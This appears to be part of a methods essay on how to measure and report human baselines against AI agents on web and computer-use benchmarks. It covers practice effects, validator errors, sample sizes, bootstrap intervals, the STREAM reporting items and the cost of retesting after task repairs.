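People lead the agent by about 6 points on overall strict scores, but reporting only that figure would leave out the effects of practice and validator errors. The agent scores 12.5 points more than people on their first task, while practised people score about 9 points more than the agent that could also learn. The validator had rejected four correct attempts from each side, but it had accepted six bad ones from the agent and only two from people, so review widens people's overall lead to 9.4 points.

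The estimate in the first row is very uncertain, and its interval includes the agent's 75%. A regression on the logarithm of position uses all 128 attempts but barely reduces the uncertainty, estimating first-task success at 64% with an interval from 42% to 81%. The team would need around 90 first attempts to get within about 10 points either way. The cheapest way to get them is to recruit another 74 people for a single task each.

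The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat a person's eight attempts as independent. *Beyond Task Completion* used a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups, such as participants and tasks, as well as single attempts, and measures how much the result varies. Resampling whole groups matters when people differ widely. The paper's six participants, all experienced terminal users, scored between 61.9% and 86.9% on their first attempts at the same 84 tasks.

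The team should also publish results for each task. In that study, people averaged 76.4% and the agent 82.9%, but the agent did well on five tasks where people did badly, and the reverse was true on six others.

### What to report with the scores

The three items on human baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)* suit web tasks well. Besides describing the participants, a report has to give at least their scores and the time and resources they had. For full credit, it must also give the uncertainty in the scores, how long a typical question took, how the researchers motivated participants, any important differences between the human and AI tests, and any problems during testing. An announcement like the one in WorkArena++ would count as such a problem.

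The developer's own report has to include all of this, even when somebody else ran the human test. When OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.4 had outperformed people on OSWorld, it cited the benchmark's original paper in a footnote, which would not meet this standard.

No item covers task order, practice or product familiarity, so a web study should add those, along with the version of the tasks people attempted. Kang and colleagues also recommend reporting image size and resolution. On V*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%, while their participants scored at most 60.6%. The tests differed in several ways, including that people in the new one could not zoom in. Web agents have the same problem with blurred screenshots.

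Developers do not necessarily follow a reporting standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so an honest description of a badly designed baseline could still get full marks.

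### Objections

A study that includes practice may no longer measure novices. A practice task on an unrelated site teaches participants little about the product, but they learn it from the scored tasks. By the eighth task in the worked example, nobody is new to this kind of work. For a novice baseline, the team should use only each participant's first scored task, which means recruiting more people. But eight tasks don't make anyone an expert, so the practised score should not be used as the score of someone who has used the software every day for years.

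Repairing misleading screens also makes the test less realistic. Real office software has forms that look saved when they aren't, and an agent that can't cope with them isn't ready for the job. That is a good reason to keep such screens when testing whether an agent can work in a particular product. Nobody should then get a warning, and an unsaved form should count as a failure for everyone. If the test is about planning, misleading screens only add noise. A team that has the resources for both can give a plain version of each task to some people and a troublesome version to others, as Yin and colleagues did.

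Retesting people on short tasks takes little time compared with maintaining the benchmark. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release, and the later repairs took about ten people roughly two months, or around 3,200 hours if they worked full time. Having one person attempt each of the 369 tasks again would take 92 hours even at 15 minutes per task, and most of the tasks take far less.

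Repeating the human baseline after every task correction is much less practical for workflows that take a person an hour or more. Testing 16 people on eight such workflows would take at least 128 hours, and few teams will do that each time. They could retest only the tasks whose instructions changed and rescore the rest from saved data. A team that can't do even this should report the old human score with its date and task version, and should not subtract it from an agent's score on the new version.
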